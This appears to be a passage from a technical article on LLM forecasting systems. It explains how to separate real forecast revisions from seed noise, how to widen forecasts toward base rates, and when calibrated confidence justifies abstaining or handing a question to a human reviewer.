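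Part of any revision to a forecast may be noise. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), rerunning a forecaster built on Qwen2.5-7B with a new random seed changed its forecasts by an average of 6 points, even though each forecast was the median of five samples. The researchers also added balanced articles to measure how much the forecast would move when the model was given any extra text to read. A developer can run both checks and count a revision as a response to news only if it is larger than the change from either check.

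Another test needs no human crowd. If a forecaster uses its information properly, the squared changes in its forecast from the first day to the outcome add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast, or 0.21 for questions that start at 30%. A lower average suggests that the bot reacts too little, and a higher one that it overreacts or is noisy. With noise as large as in *The Corroboration Illusion*, the squared changes over about 37 reruns would add up to 0.21 even without any news. Averaging more runs for each forecast reduces this noise.

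### When to widen, abstain or hand over

If someone needs a number and the old record is still partly relevant, the developer can widen the forecast, which for a probability means moving it toward the base rate. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the usual evidence no longer predicts the outcome, in which case the base rate of 20% is the best forecast. A 90% forecast then becomes 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. For numeric forecasts, the developer can widen the intervals until they would have covered recent outcomes at the stated rate.

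Whether to hand a question to a person depends on the costs. Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs $1,000, a review costs $50, and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time. A review then costs $70 on average, including the reviewers' mistakes, so it pays whenever the system's answer has more than a 7% chance of being wrong. This threshold works only if the system's confidence is calibrated. If answers with 97% confidence are right only 85% of the time, the system will skip reviewing them, and each will cost an average of $150 instead of $70.

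The system also has to pick the right questions to hand over. Zollo and colleagues let reasoning models skip their least certain answers. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose more when confidence was learned from agreement between pairs of responses than when the models stated it in writing. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, the calibrator's estimate of its own uncertainty predicted forecasting errors better than the models' written confidence did. That result may partly reflect how Brier scoring works, since the estimate tends to be largest for forecasts near 50%, where penalties vary least and are high on average even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

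A system that abstains from a question should still log a private forecast. Otherwise the record will contain only questions that were easy for it, and nobody will know when it can safely resume answering harder ones.

Abstention thresholds still let some wrong answers through. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, their full system abstained on only about 40% of the items, and all its other answers were wrong. No threshold would have been safe after some changes of subject. When the smaller model sorted bank customers' messages and financial tweets into unfamiliar categories, even the most confident 5% of its answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. A person should handle all such questions until new outcomes show that the model's confidence once again separates right answers from wrong ones.
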